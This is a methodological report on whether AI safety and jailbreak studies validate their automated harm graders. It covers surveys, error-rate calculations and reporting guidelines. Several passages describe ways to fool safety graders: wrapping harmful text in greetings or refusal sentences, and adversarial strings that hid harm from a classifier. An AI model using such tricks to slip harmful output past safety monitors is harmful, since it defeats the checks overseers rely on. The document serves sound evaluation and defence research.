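The four studies compared above can't show how common grader checks are, because papers that describe a check are easier to find than papers that omit one. There seems to be no published count of how many safety or jailbreak papers validate their graders, but researchers have made such counts in two neighbouring fields, language generation and health care.

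### Papers on language generation

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed research on natural language generation, which covers tasks such as translation, summarisation and dialogue. They collected 14,171 papers from four conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Three language models answered four yes-or-no questions about each paper, such as whether the researchers used a language model to assess outputs. A fourth model then checked the majority answer against the paper's text. Dropping papers on other subjects and rarer tasks left 3,334, of which 679 used a language-model grader.

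| Papers with a language-model grader | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compare it with human judgments | 254 | 37.4% |
| Include human judgments but don't compare them | 179 | 26.4% |
| Include no human judgments | 246 | 36.2% |
| Total | 679 | 100% |

The survey's headline figure is that fewer than 8% of papers (254 of 3,334) validate a grader against human judgments. However, four fifths of the 3,334 papers don't use a language-model grader. Among those that do, 37.4% validate it.

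In the survey, 16% of all papers from 2025 validated a grader and 46% used one, so about 35% of the papers that used a grader validated it. That is close to the average for the whole period. The number of unvalidated results has grown mainly because the use of graders has grown, from under 1% of papers before 2023.

Language models produced these counts, so the counts also contain errors. Nine researchers read 90 papers to see whether each one compared its grader with human judgments, and they agreed with the language model on 80 of them (88.9%). If all ten errors went the same way, the true number of validating papers could be between about 206 and 302 (30% to 44% of the 679).

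In a separate check on 110 papers, the models flagged every paper that used a grader, but 16% of the papers they flagged didn't use one. If that rate held for the 679, only about 570 would have used a grader, and the 254 would be 45% of them. A later filter removed some of these mistakes, so the true adjustment is probably smaller.

A paper counts as validated even if its grader did badly. Yang and colleagues had people extract the results from 70 papers by hand, and the median correlation between grader and human judgments was around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence.

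These findings apply only loosely to safety papers, because the survey left out classification tasks and covered only language-processing conferences. HarmBench appeared at ICML, and StrongREJECT and WildGuard at NeurIPS, both machine-learning conferences outside the survey. There is some overlap, since safety researchers also often use chat models as graders and some of the surveyed dialogue papers asked graders about toxicity. Safety researchers might validate their graders more often than the surveyed researchers do, because their headline result usually depends on a single yes-or-no label that is easy to compare with a person's. They might also validate less often, because someone has to read the harmful text.

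### Studies in health care

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) screened 11,727 studies and included 49 in which a language model graded output on a medical task. The median number of human evaluators was 2.

| Human evaluators | Studies |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 1 to 4 | 21 |
| 5 to 19 | 10 |
| 20 or more | 5 |

Among the 36 studies that involved anyone, the median was 3. The benchmark HealthBench, at the top of the range, engaged 262 physicians.

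These are counts of people, so they don't show how large the validation sets were. Some of the evaluators only wrote reference answers, or read a sample of the grader's verdicts afterwards without comparing them item by item with their own labels, so their work can't produce an agreement rate. At most, then, 36 studies (73%) measured agreement with people. That 73% isn't comparable with the 37.4% for language generation, which counts only explicit comparisons.

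Tests for bias were rarer, appearing in only 13 of the 49 studies. Three tested whether the order of the answers changed the verdict, two whether the grader favoured its own model family, and one whether it favoured long answers. Since 36 studies involved people and 36 did no bias testing, at least 23 involved people but didn't test for bias. Such a study could easily miss a shortcut like the one in the apology experiments. Li and colleagues also found that 40% of studies didn't publish the grader's instructions, so nobody else could run the same grader to check it.

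Some safety work, like health care, needs expert labellers, and experts often disagree. In MedHELM, another medical benchmark, clinicians agreed with each other at 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a panel of graders agreed with the clinicians at 0.47. If a safety paper reported only a figure like 0.47, its grader would look poor, even though it might be doing as well as a second expert.

But the review doesn't give a rate for jailbreak papers, because its studies concern clinical documents, medical questions and communication with patients. Neither survey covers companies' system cards.

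### What researchers claim about jailbreak papers

The closest thing to a count for jailbreak research is the ranking in *JailbreakEval* (2024) of the methods papers use to decide whether an attack succeeded. Human annotation was a leading method early on but had fallen to third place by 2024, which *JailbreakEval* attributes to the time and money it takes. The ranking covers papers in which people did the grading, but it doesn't show how often people checked automated graders.

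Two papers from 2026 make opposite claims about how often studies validate their graders. Gao writes that the grader "is rarely checked", while Mu writes that jailbreak studies "commonly validate their chosen evaluator independently". Neither gives a count or cites a survey. Each claim also helps to justify the paper it appears in, since Gao's check of graders is more valuable if few other studies do one, and Mu's test of six graders on the same data is more valuable if other studies have been running separate tests.

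Gao cites studies that found graders unreliable, which is a good reason to check them but doesn't show how many researchers do. Mu describes six graders whose makers validated them under different conditions, which shows only what makers do. Both claims could be right if people who build graders usually validate them and people who use someone else's usually don't. This is a guess, but it fits the other available testimony.

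Beyer and colleagues criticize researchers for not verifying graders on new attacks and defences. They cite three papers that added human verification and write that others fail to specify how they graded responses, but they don't name any of those others. These examples are not enough to estimate how often published safety results include validation evidence.

### Inherited validation

A paper has inherited validation if it uses someone else's grader and relies on the validation evidence that came with it. Human labels were collected for several common graders when they were released.

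- HarmBench's classifier (2024) has the 596 responses that Gao reused, with three annotators each.
- For StrongREJECT (2024), Souly and colleagues recruited five labellers through the company LabelBox. They labelled four models' responses to 60 harmful requests, with 17 jailbreak methods.
- JailbreakBench's makers (2024) validated their grader against the majority vote of three labellers.
- The three annotators of JADES's 400 responses agreed at 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle ordered labels and more than two labellers.
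- For JailMeter's 330 responses, Mu lists neither a number of annotators nor an agreement figure.

Even careful validation at a grader's release may not cover how a later paper uses the grader. Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with seven other graders by measuring how closely each grader's scores predicted human scores. If a later paper applies a cut-off to StrongREJECT's scores to label responses "harmful" or "not harmful", the average error in the scores doesn't give the false-positive rate of those labels.

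A paper that uses an existing grader always scores new responses, so the validation figures published with the grader may not apply to them, especially when the paper tests a new attack or defence.

A paper can also cite a grader's original validation while using a model that the validation never covered, because the instructions for StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench are text that anyone can give to any chat model. Mu changed the chat model in five graders but measured the results against human labels. Nguyen and colleagues ran StrongREJECT's instructions on a Qwen model without human labels, so the error rates of that version are unknown.

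Some changes to a grader can be checked without new human labels. Gao compared the compressed HarmBench classifier's output with the predictions HarmBench had already published. About eight of the 596 labels differed, so compression changed the classifier's accuracy on that set by at most about 1.3 points. This check works only if the grader's makers published their predictions, and it doesn't show how accurate the grader is on new responses.

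### Borrowed graders that researchers checked again

*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) adapts a grader from another project, AdvPrefix, to judge conversations instead of single responses. Three experts labelled 100 conversations, and the grader matched the majority label on 98% of them. It matched all 91 labels on which the experts were unanimous and seven of the other nine.

The 91% and the 98% aren't directly comparable, because the first requires three people to agree and the second requires the grader to match the majority label. It is fairer to compare pairs. If the labels were yes or no, two experts agreed with each other 94% of the time, and the grader agreed with an individual expert 96% of the time. That is very good, but the published figures don't show how many of the 100 conversations were successful jailbreaks. If 90 were, both of the grader's errors could have been among the other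 ten, giving a false-positive rate of 20%.

The experts also followed the grader's own rules, which cover only the model's last message. *Jailbreak Distillation* warns that attacks that spread harmful content over several messages may score too low. The human labels can't be used to measure how often this happens, because the experts ignored the earlier messages too.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports a less favourable result using the grading procedure for AIRBench, a safety benchmark. One annotator labelled 200 responses from two small models and agreed with the automated verdict on 80.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.598.

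An earlier check, done before the annotator was trained on the benchmark's scoring rules, gave 74.1% and 0.484. Some of the improvement may have come from the annotator learning to apply the rules as the grader does.

The paper also gives precision and recall under a slightly different rule, which counts gibberish as a failure. They imply these counts:

| | Annotator: failure | Annotator: no failure | Total |
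|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: failure | 77 | 23 | 100 |
| Grader: no failure | 19 | 81 | 100 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

The grader's failure rate is 50% and the annotator's is 48%, so the overall rate is nearly right even though they disagree on 42 of the 200 responses. But the individual labels matter in this paper because it repeats evaluations to find hidden failures. The grader wrongly flagged 22% of the responses that the annotator passed, and each repeat adds another chance of a false flag.

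### A check that supports less than it seems to

A survey that recorded only whether a paper compares its grader with human labels would count both of those papers as validated. It would also count *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which tests a method for training safer models. GPT-4o-mini graded every response, and the researchers compared its grades with human labels on 200 responses, half of which it had labeled unsafe and half safe. The grades matched the human labels on 93% of them. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the grader had labeled an unsafe response safe.

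The paper concludes that its harmful response rates are "mild under-estimates for every method". That is probably true when the rates are high, but it may not be when they are low. Human reviewers found 13 unsafe responses among 100 that the grader had called safe, and as the reported rate falls, responses graded safe make up a larger share of the total. The next table applies the sample's error rates to three hypothetical results.

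| Reported harmful rate | Rate that people would give |
|---|---|
| 50% | 56.0% |
| 10% | 21.6% |
| 2% | 14.7% |

The lower rows are probably too pessimistic, because the 200 responses include some from models without the safety training, and the grader may have missed more harm in those than in the plain refusals of a well-trained model. Counts for each training method would show whether it did. Without them, the 93% supports the claim that the grader errs towards "safe", but not the claim that this tendency is "mild".

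### Human checking without a figure

Some papers mention a human check but don't report its result. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six jailbreak defences on six open models, producing 13,800 records. Llama Guard 3 labelled the responses using the paper's own definition of compliance. Three annotators then independently checked "a subset" of the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote, following a procedure from JailbreakBench. The description doesn't include the size of the subset or how often the annotators overruled the grader.

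The paper by Pratap and colleagues adopts JailbreakBench's validation method but doesn't report the numbers that method is meant to produce. It gives significance tests and confidence intervals for its rates, so readers can judge the sampling error in the results but not the grader's error.

The missing figure matters for one of the paper's most striking results, that a defence can make a model less safe. SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt with random character changes and takes a vote on the responses, raised the attack success rate on the model Phi-4 from 24 to 38 out of 100. If the true rate was 24% both times and the grader made no errors on the undefended model, the grader would have to wrongly flag 14 of the 76 safe outcomes under SmoothLLM, or 18%.

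A false-positive rate of 18% would be high but not unusual, since the HarmBench classifier's was 16% on Gao's set. Llama Guard 3 clearly doesn't make that many errors on every model, because it flagged none of the 400 responses from the four models that resisted every undefended attack. But those were probably plain refusals, and Phi-4's responses to garbled prompts may be harder to grade. The researchers could test this by labelling Phi-4's 200 results with and without the defence.

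### Why researchers leave the evidence out

The reason sources give most often is cost. Beyer and colleagues call the cost of human annotators prohibitive, and Mu describes expert evaluation as costly and difficult to scale. These are good reasons not to have people label every response, but a validation sample is much smaller. *JailbreakEval* cites a team that paid its annotators $27.50 an hour. At that rate, having two people label 200 responses would cost $275 if each response took 90 seconds, as in Jia and colleagues' study.

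The cost argument is stronger when harm is rare. At a 2% base rate, finding 30 harmful responses requires 1,500 random ones, and labelling each of those twice would cost about $2,060. Specialists cost more than ordinary annotators. Beyer and colleagues add that manual checks become impractical as a study covers more languages. Even so, they consider it manageable to check about 100 examples by hand for any new attack or defence. Gao's check of 80 altered responses had no outside funding and relied partly on a volunteer.

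The cost of collecting human judgments can't explain every missing comparison. Of the 179 language-generation papers that used both a grader and human judgments but didn't compare them, 76.3% (about 137) measured at least one quality both ways. Yang and colleagues conclude that a comparison was generally feasible in these papers but not reported. In some of them, people and the grader may have judged different outputs, in which case a comparison would have required more labels.

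Having to expose annotators to harmful text may also deter researchers from validating graders against human labels. Gao dealt with this by telling annotators in advance what they would read and letting them stop at any time.

Some researchers check their graders but withhold the material others would need to repeat the check. Gao published the code and the overall results but, to avoid redistributing harmful text, not the human label for each altered response. Pratap and colleagues published their attack prompts but not the harmful responses. Both decisions are reasonable, but researchers could still publish validation results as a list of item numbers and verdicts, or as counts of true and false positives and negatives, since neither contains harmful text.

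## Which figures reporting guidelines ask for and where they disagree

Reporting guidelines recommend comparing a grader with human labels but differ on which figures to report. Most don't call for counts of true and false positives and negatives.

### What current guidelines ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI companies should disclose about a new model's results on chemical and biological tests. If a program graded the answers, the company must at least state whether it compared the program with human experts, compared it with another grader or made no comparison. Full credit also requires a statistic, such as Cohen's kappa or Spearman's correlation, unless the company made no comparison and briefly explains why. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that anyone checked the grader. This fits the standard's purpose, which is to rate how well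 companies report their tests, not how good the tests are.

Governments have started to publish advice too. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells outside evaluators to validate graders against human judgments on a representative sample. It also suggests measuring agreement between several graders and using prediction-powered inference. The guidance builds partly on a NIST draft that was open for comment until March 31, 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). It doesn't require any particular statistic or cover jailbreak and refusal testing.

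The Network also suggests searching transcripts for refusal phrases, but it asks for human labels only when a language model does the searching. Phrase lists also need to be checked against human labels, since one missed 44% of the refusals in the biosecurity study.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, list 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a grader. They ask how researchers built the test set, whether it includes hard cases, whether the grader's validity and reliability were tested, and whether the reported results include any that aren't averaged together. They recommend combining a random sample with hard cases. They mention correlation with human judgments as a popular check but don't require it, and they set no threshold because what is good enough depends on the task. They say moderate agreement may be acceptable if it matches the state of the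 art or suits the intended use.

Matching the state of the art is a weak test for safety graders, because the best chat-model grader in the toxin-design study caught only 17.5% of the dangerous sequences.

Two papers on jailbreaks are more specific. Gao recommends four practices for any paper that reports an attack success rate:

- Name the grader and give its precision and recall on a human-labelled slice of the same data.
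- Publish the rate multiplied by precision next to the raw rate.
- Test whether harmless changes to a response fool the grader.
- Prefer a trained classifier to a chat model.

Nguyen and colleagues want researchers to keep the human label for every response they check, and to report errors separately for each attack or type of harm where the sample is large enough. They also want researchers to validate a grader again whenever its model or task changes, or when they use its scores to pick the best of several responses. Nguyen and colleagues admit that they had not validated their own main grader.

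None of these authors sets a minimum level of agreement.

### Testing whether a grader is easy to fool

Gao's third practice comes from an experiment that added harmless text, such as a friendly greeting or a claim that the material was educational, around the unchanged harmful text in responses that graders had correctly flagged. At least one of four additions reversed the verdict on 57% to 100% of responses, depending on which of three chat models was grading. A single refusal sentence at the start reversed 39% to 88%. For the HarmBench classifier, the four additions together reversed 3.4%.

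These additions all make harmful text look harmless, so the test measures how easily a grader misses harm. That is the right test for a developer who claims that a model is safe. A paper that claims to have found a strong attack needs the opposite test, because false positives would inflate its result. One such test would put "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" in front of harmless responses and count how many the grader flags.

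Nguyen and colleagues write that an attack that uses a grader's scores to choose its next prompt may also collect false positives, by finding prompts that get high scores but no useful help. They advise using a separate grader for the final result where possible.

They also advise running the grader again on the same responses and reporting its consistency separately from its agreement with people.

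### One summary figure or the full table

A single figure is easy to compare across papers. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a good disclosure, in which three biologists regrade a random 192 of 1,920 responses and their grades have a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with the grader's. Spearman's correlation measures how similarly the grader and the experts rank the responses, so it can't show whether the grader's scores are all too low.

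In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), language models graded up to 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked out of 100. Three of the seven graders are shown here.

| Grader | Correlation with human marks | Average difference from human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | −41.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.69 | −10.2 |
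| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | −6.3 |

Someone choosing by correlation would pick the grader whose marks were 41 points too low. The graders used a slightly modified marking scheme, which may explain part of the gap. If a safety paper counted every score above a cut-off as harmful, a shift of that size could put most harmful responses below the cut-off.

Percentage agreement has a similar weakness. The grading system in *AI Security Leaderboard* agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 responses, but it missed a third of the true jailbreaks in biology.

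For a yes-or-no grader, reporting the four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives) is better than reporting any single figure because readers can calculate the rest from them. An author who wants to highlight one statistic can put it in the abstract and still report the counts.

### Kappa or error rates

Researchers can calculate kappa for two people as easily as for a person and a grader, but it doesn't show the size or direction of a grader's errors. The invented grader in the 5,000-response example and the HarmBench classifier on Gao's set have almost the same kappa, but the invented grader overstates the harmful rate by 1.1 points and the classifier by 7.6.

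Error rates require a reference label that everyone treats as correct. Labels that people have agreed on can reasonably serve as the reference for a grader, but when two people disagree, neither person's label can. Authors should therefore probably report error rates for the grader and kappa or raw agreement between the people.

When graders give scores, the word "kappa" is ambiguous. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports three kappas for each grader. For the same set of marks from one general-purpose model, the ordinary kappa is 0.161 and the quadratic kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, is 0.599.

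### A fixed threshold or a comparison with people

The advantage of a fixed threshold, such as a kappa of 0.8, is that researchers can set it before they see the results, as Chang and colleagues did with WildGuard, and then can't lower it when the grader falls short. But the number is arbitrary, because kappa depends on the base rate.

The alternative is to accept a grader that agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark built on detective cases, used this rule. Human markers agreed with each other on 88.6% of grades, and the best of five grader versions agreed with them on 87.4%, which the researchers called close enough. The worst version agreed with them on 85.2%, and without a margin set in advance, it's hard to say whether that would have been close enough too.

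A rule that judges a grader against human-human agreement is too lenient when people agree poorly. In the handwritten-exam study, the average quadratic kappa between pairs of qualified markers was only 0.551, and markers gave exactly the same mark on 19.6% of the criteria. A general-purpose model with no special training scored higher, at 0.599. If human labels for harm were that inconsistent, researchers should first write a clearer definition of harm.

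A better threshold is the size of error that would change the paper's conclusion. The 1.1-point overestimate in the 5,000-response example is small enough for a claim that an attack succeeds less than 10% of the time, but too large for a claim that a defence lowered the rate from 8% to 7%.

### Shared labels or fresh labels

Mu argues that researchers waste effort when each study validates its own grader, often on different data and against different baselines. Testing every grader on the same labelled responses makes the results comparable and spreads the cost. It also helps small teams that can't pay for labels.

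However, Chehbouni and colleagues warn that researchers often assume an earlier validation carries over to new tasks, when validity depends on how and where people use the scores. Shared sets also become outdated, and the responses in both of Mu's sets come from models that date from 2024 or earlier. Both sets are in English. Once a set is public, developers may also tune new graders on it, which would inflate those graders' results on that set.

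A shared set of labels is useful for choosing between graders, while a fresh sample shows how far off a particular published rate is. A paper that has the budget for only one should collect fresh labels, because readers can look up the shared results themselves.

The guidelines also differ on whether researchers can tune and test a grader on the same labels. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a single trial set for both purposes, but they also ask for a check of the final scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls reusing tuning data for final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes in measuring what models can do. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the test items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result.

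The principle applies to graders, but those proportions would work badly. A quarter of the 600 labels in the example would include only about one of the four harmful responses that the grader missed, so it would provide almost no information about recall. Researchers would do better to tune on a small set and keep most of the labels for the final test. The Network notes that the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentage.

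### Whether to publish a corrected rate

Gao wants the corrected rate reported next to the raw one to show how much the grader's false positives matter. In the example, multiplying the raw rate of 8.0% by the precision of 75% gives 6.0%. The human estimate is 6.9%, so the correction replaces an overestimate of 1.1 points with an underestimate of 0.9 points.

The 6.0% is still useful if the paper describes it accurately. It estimates the share of responses that the grader flagged and people would confirm as harmful, so it is a lower limit on the true rate. Calling it "the corrected attack success rate" suggests that it also accounts for harmful responses the grader missed.

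A fuller correction also adds back the harmful responses that the grader missed, but people found only 4 of those. The uncertainty from that small count alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 6.4% to 8.3%, a range that includes the uncorrected 8.0%. A corrected rate of 6.9% with no interval would look more precise than the raw rate without being much more certain.

Corrections can also mislead when attacks get several tries, because a grader's precision on single responses doesn't carry over to requests. Authors should always publish the raw rate, and add a corrected rate only with its interval, formula and the counts behind it.

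### Trained classifiers or chat models

In Mu's test, JADES and StrongREJECT, which ran on a chat model, beat the HarmBench classifier on both labelled sets, so Gao's preference for trained classifiers doesn't hold as a general rule.

Mu's results also don't clearly favor chat models. On the larger set, StrongREJECT graded only five more of the 400 responses correctly than the HarmBench classifier did, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The classifier also did better than the chat-model graders that give a single verdict.

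Gao's better argument is its experiment with added text, which affected the classifier far less than the chat models. Mu didn't run a similar test. StrongREJECT scores refusals as zero, so a refusal sentence before harmful instructions might lead it to wrongly score them as zero, though the same rule may help it on ordinary responses.

The classifier can still be fooled by someone with access to its internal weights. Gao used them to find short strings of text that hid harm from the classifier in 21 of 30 responses. This matters mainly if someone is trying to beat the grader.

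Researchers with a labelled sample can choose a grader without a general rule. They can run several graders on the sample at little extra cost, use one part to pick the best, and report that grader's error rates on the rest.

### A model disclosure

The disclosure below uses the figures from the 5,000-response example. The details about the labellers' agreement, the added refusal sentence and the repeat run are also invented.

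| Sentence in the paper | The reader's question |
|---|---|
| "Our grader is version 2 of Model X with the instructions in the appendix, and it labels a response harmful if it gives usable help with the request." | What counts as harmful, and could I run the same grader? |
| "It flagged 400 of 5,000 responses, a harmful rate of 8.0%." | What did the grader report before any adjustment? |
| "After we had finished editing the instructions, we drew 200 of the flagged responses and 400 of the other 4,600 at random." | Do the labels come from this study's responses, and did the authors tune the grader on them? |
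| "Two paid labellers read all 600 without seeing the grader's verdicts. They agreed on 570 before discussing the rest, and the grader agreed with each of them on about 91%." | Can I trust the human labels, and how does the grader compare with a second person? |
| "They judged 150 of the 200 flagged responses and 4 of the 400 others harmful." | Can I check the statistics myself? |
| "Weighted to all 5,000 responses, precision is 75% (95% interval 69% to 80%), recall is 87% (72% to 94%) and the false-positive rate is 2.1%." | How often does the grader raise false alarms, and how much harm does it miss? |
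| "We estimate that people would have labelled 6.9% of the responses harmful (roughly 6% to 8%)." | What would the result be without the grader's errors? |
| "We found too few missed responses to estimate recall for each attack." | Can I trust comparisons between attacks? |
| "A refusal sentence added to the 150 confirmed harmful responses changed 6 verdicts, and a second run on the 600 unchanged responses changed 2." | Does the grader react to wording, and does it give the same answer twice? |

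The eighth sentence admits a gap. Without it, many readers would assume that the grader works equally well on every attack.

### What a small paper and a developer can each provide

A small paper that can't provide all of this should at least identify the grader, report the raw rate and the counts, and explain how the sample was drawn and who labelled it. Labelling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses twice would cost about $275 at the pay and speed in earlier studies.

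A sample that size measures precision fairly well but leaves recall uncertain. If people found no harm in the 100 unflagged responses, up to 3.7% of all unflagged responses could still be harmful. In the 5,000-response example, that would be about 170 missed responses, and recall could be as low as 64%. The paper should report this uncertainty and present the confirmed rate as a lower limit.

Developers can do much more, and they often need to in order to support their claims. Anthropic's 2025 system card reports harmless response rates of 98.76% for the new model and 97.27% for the previous one. If each rate came from 10,000 responses, the grader would have flagged 124 responses from the new model and 273 from the old one, few enough for people to read them all.

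People could then read 1,000 random unflagged responses from each model. If they found nothing harmful, the grader would be missing harm in at most about 0.4% of each model's unflagged responses, which is small compared with the 1.5-point gap. Having two people read all 2,397 responses would cost about $3,300 at the same pay and speed, though specialists would cost more.

A developer's release document could also give error rates by language and type of harm, along with agreement between labellers. When the grader changes, the developer can run the new one on the previous model's saved responses to keep the two models' scores comparable. If some details could help attackers, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent body and publishing its statement. The counts shouldn't need to be withheld in this way.

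Release documents from spring 2025 fell well short of this level of detail. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three of them with STREAM, which came out later. OpenAI's o3 document at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro document met at most 5 of 19 for any benchmark. But for 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three companies had published at least part of what the standard requires, so most of this reporting is already feasible.
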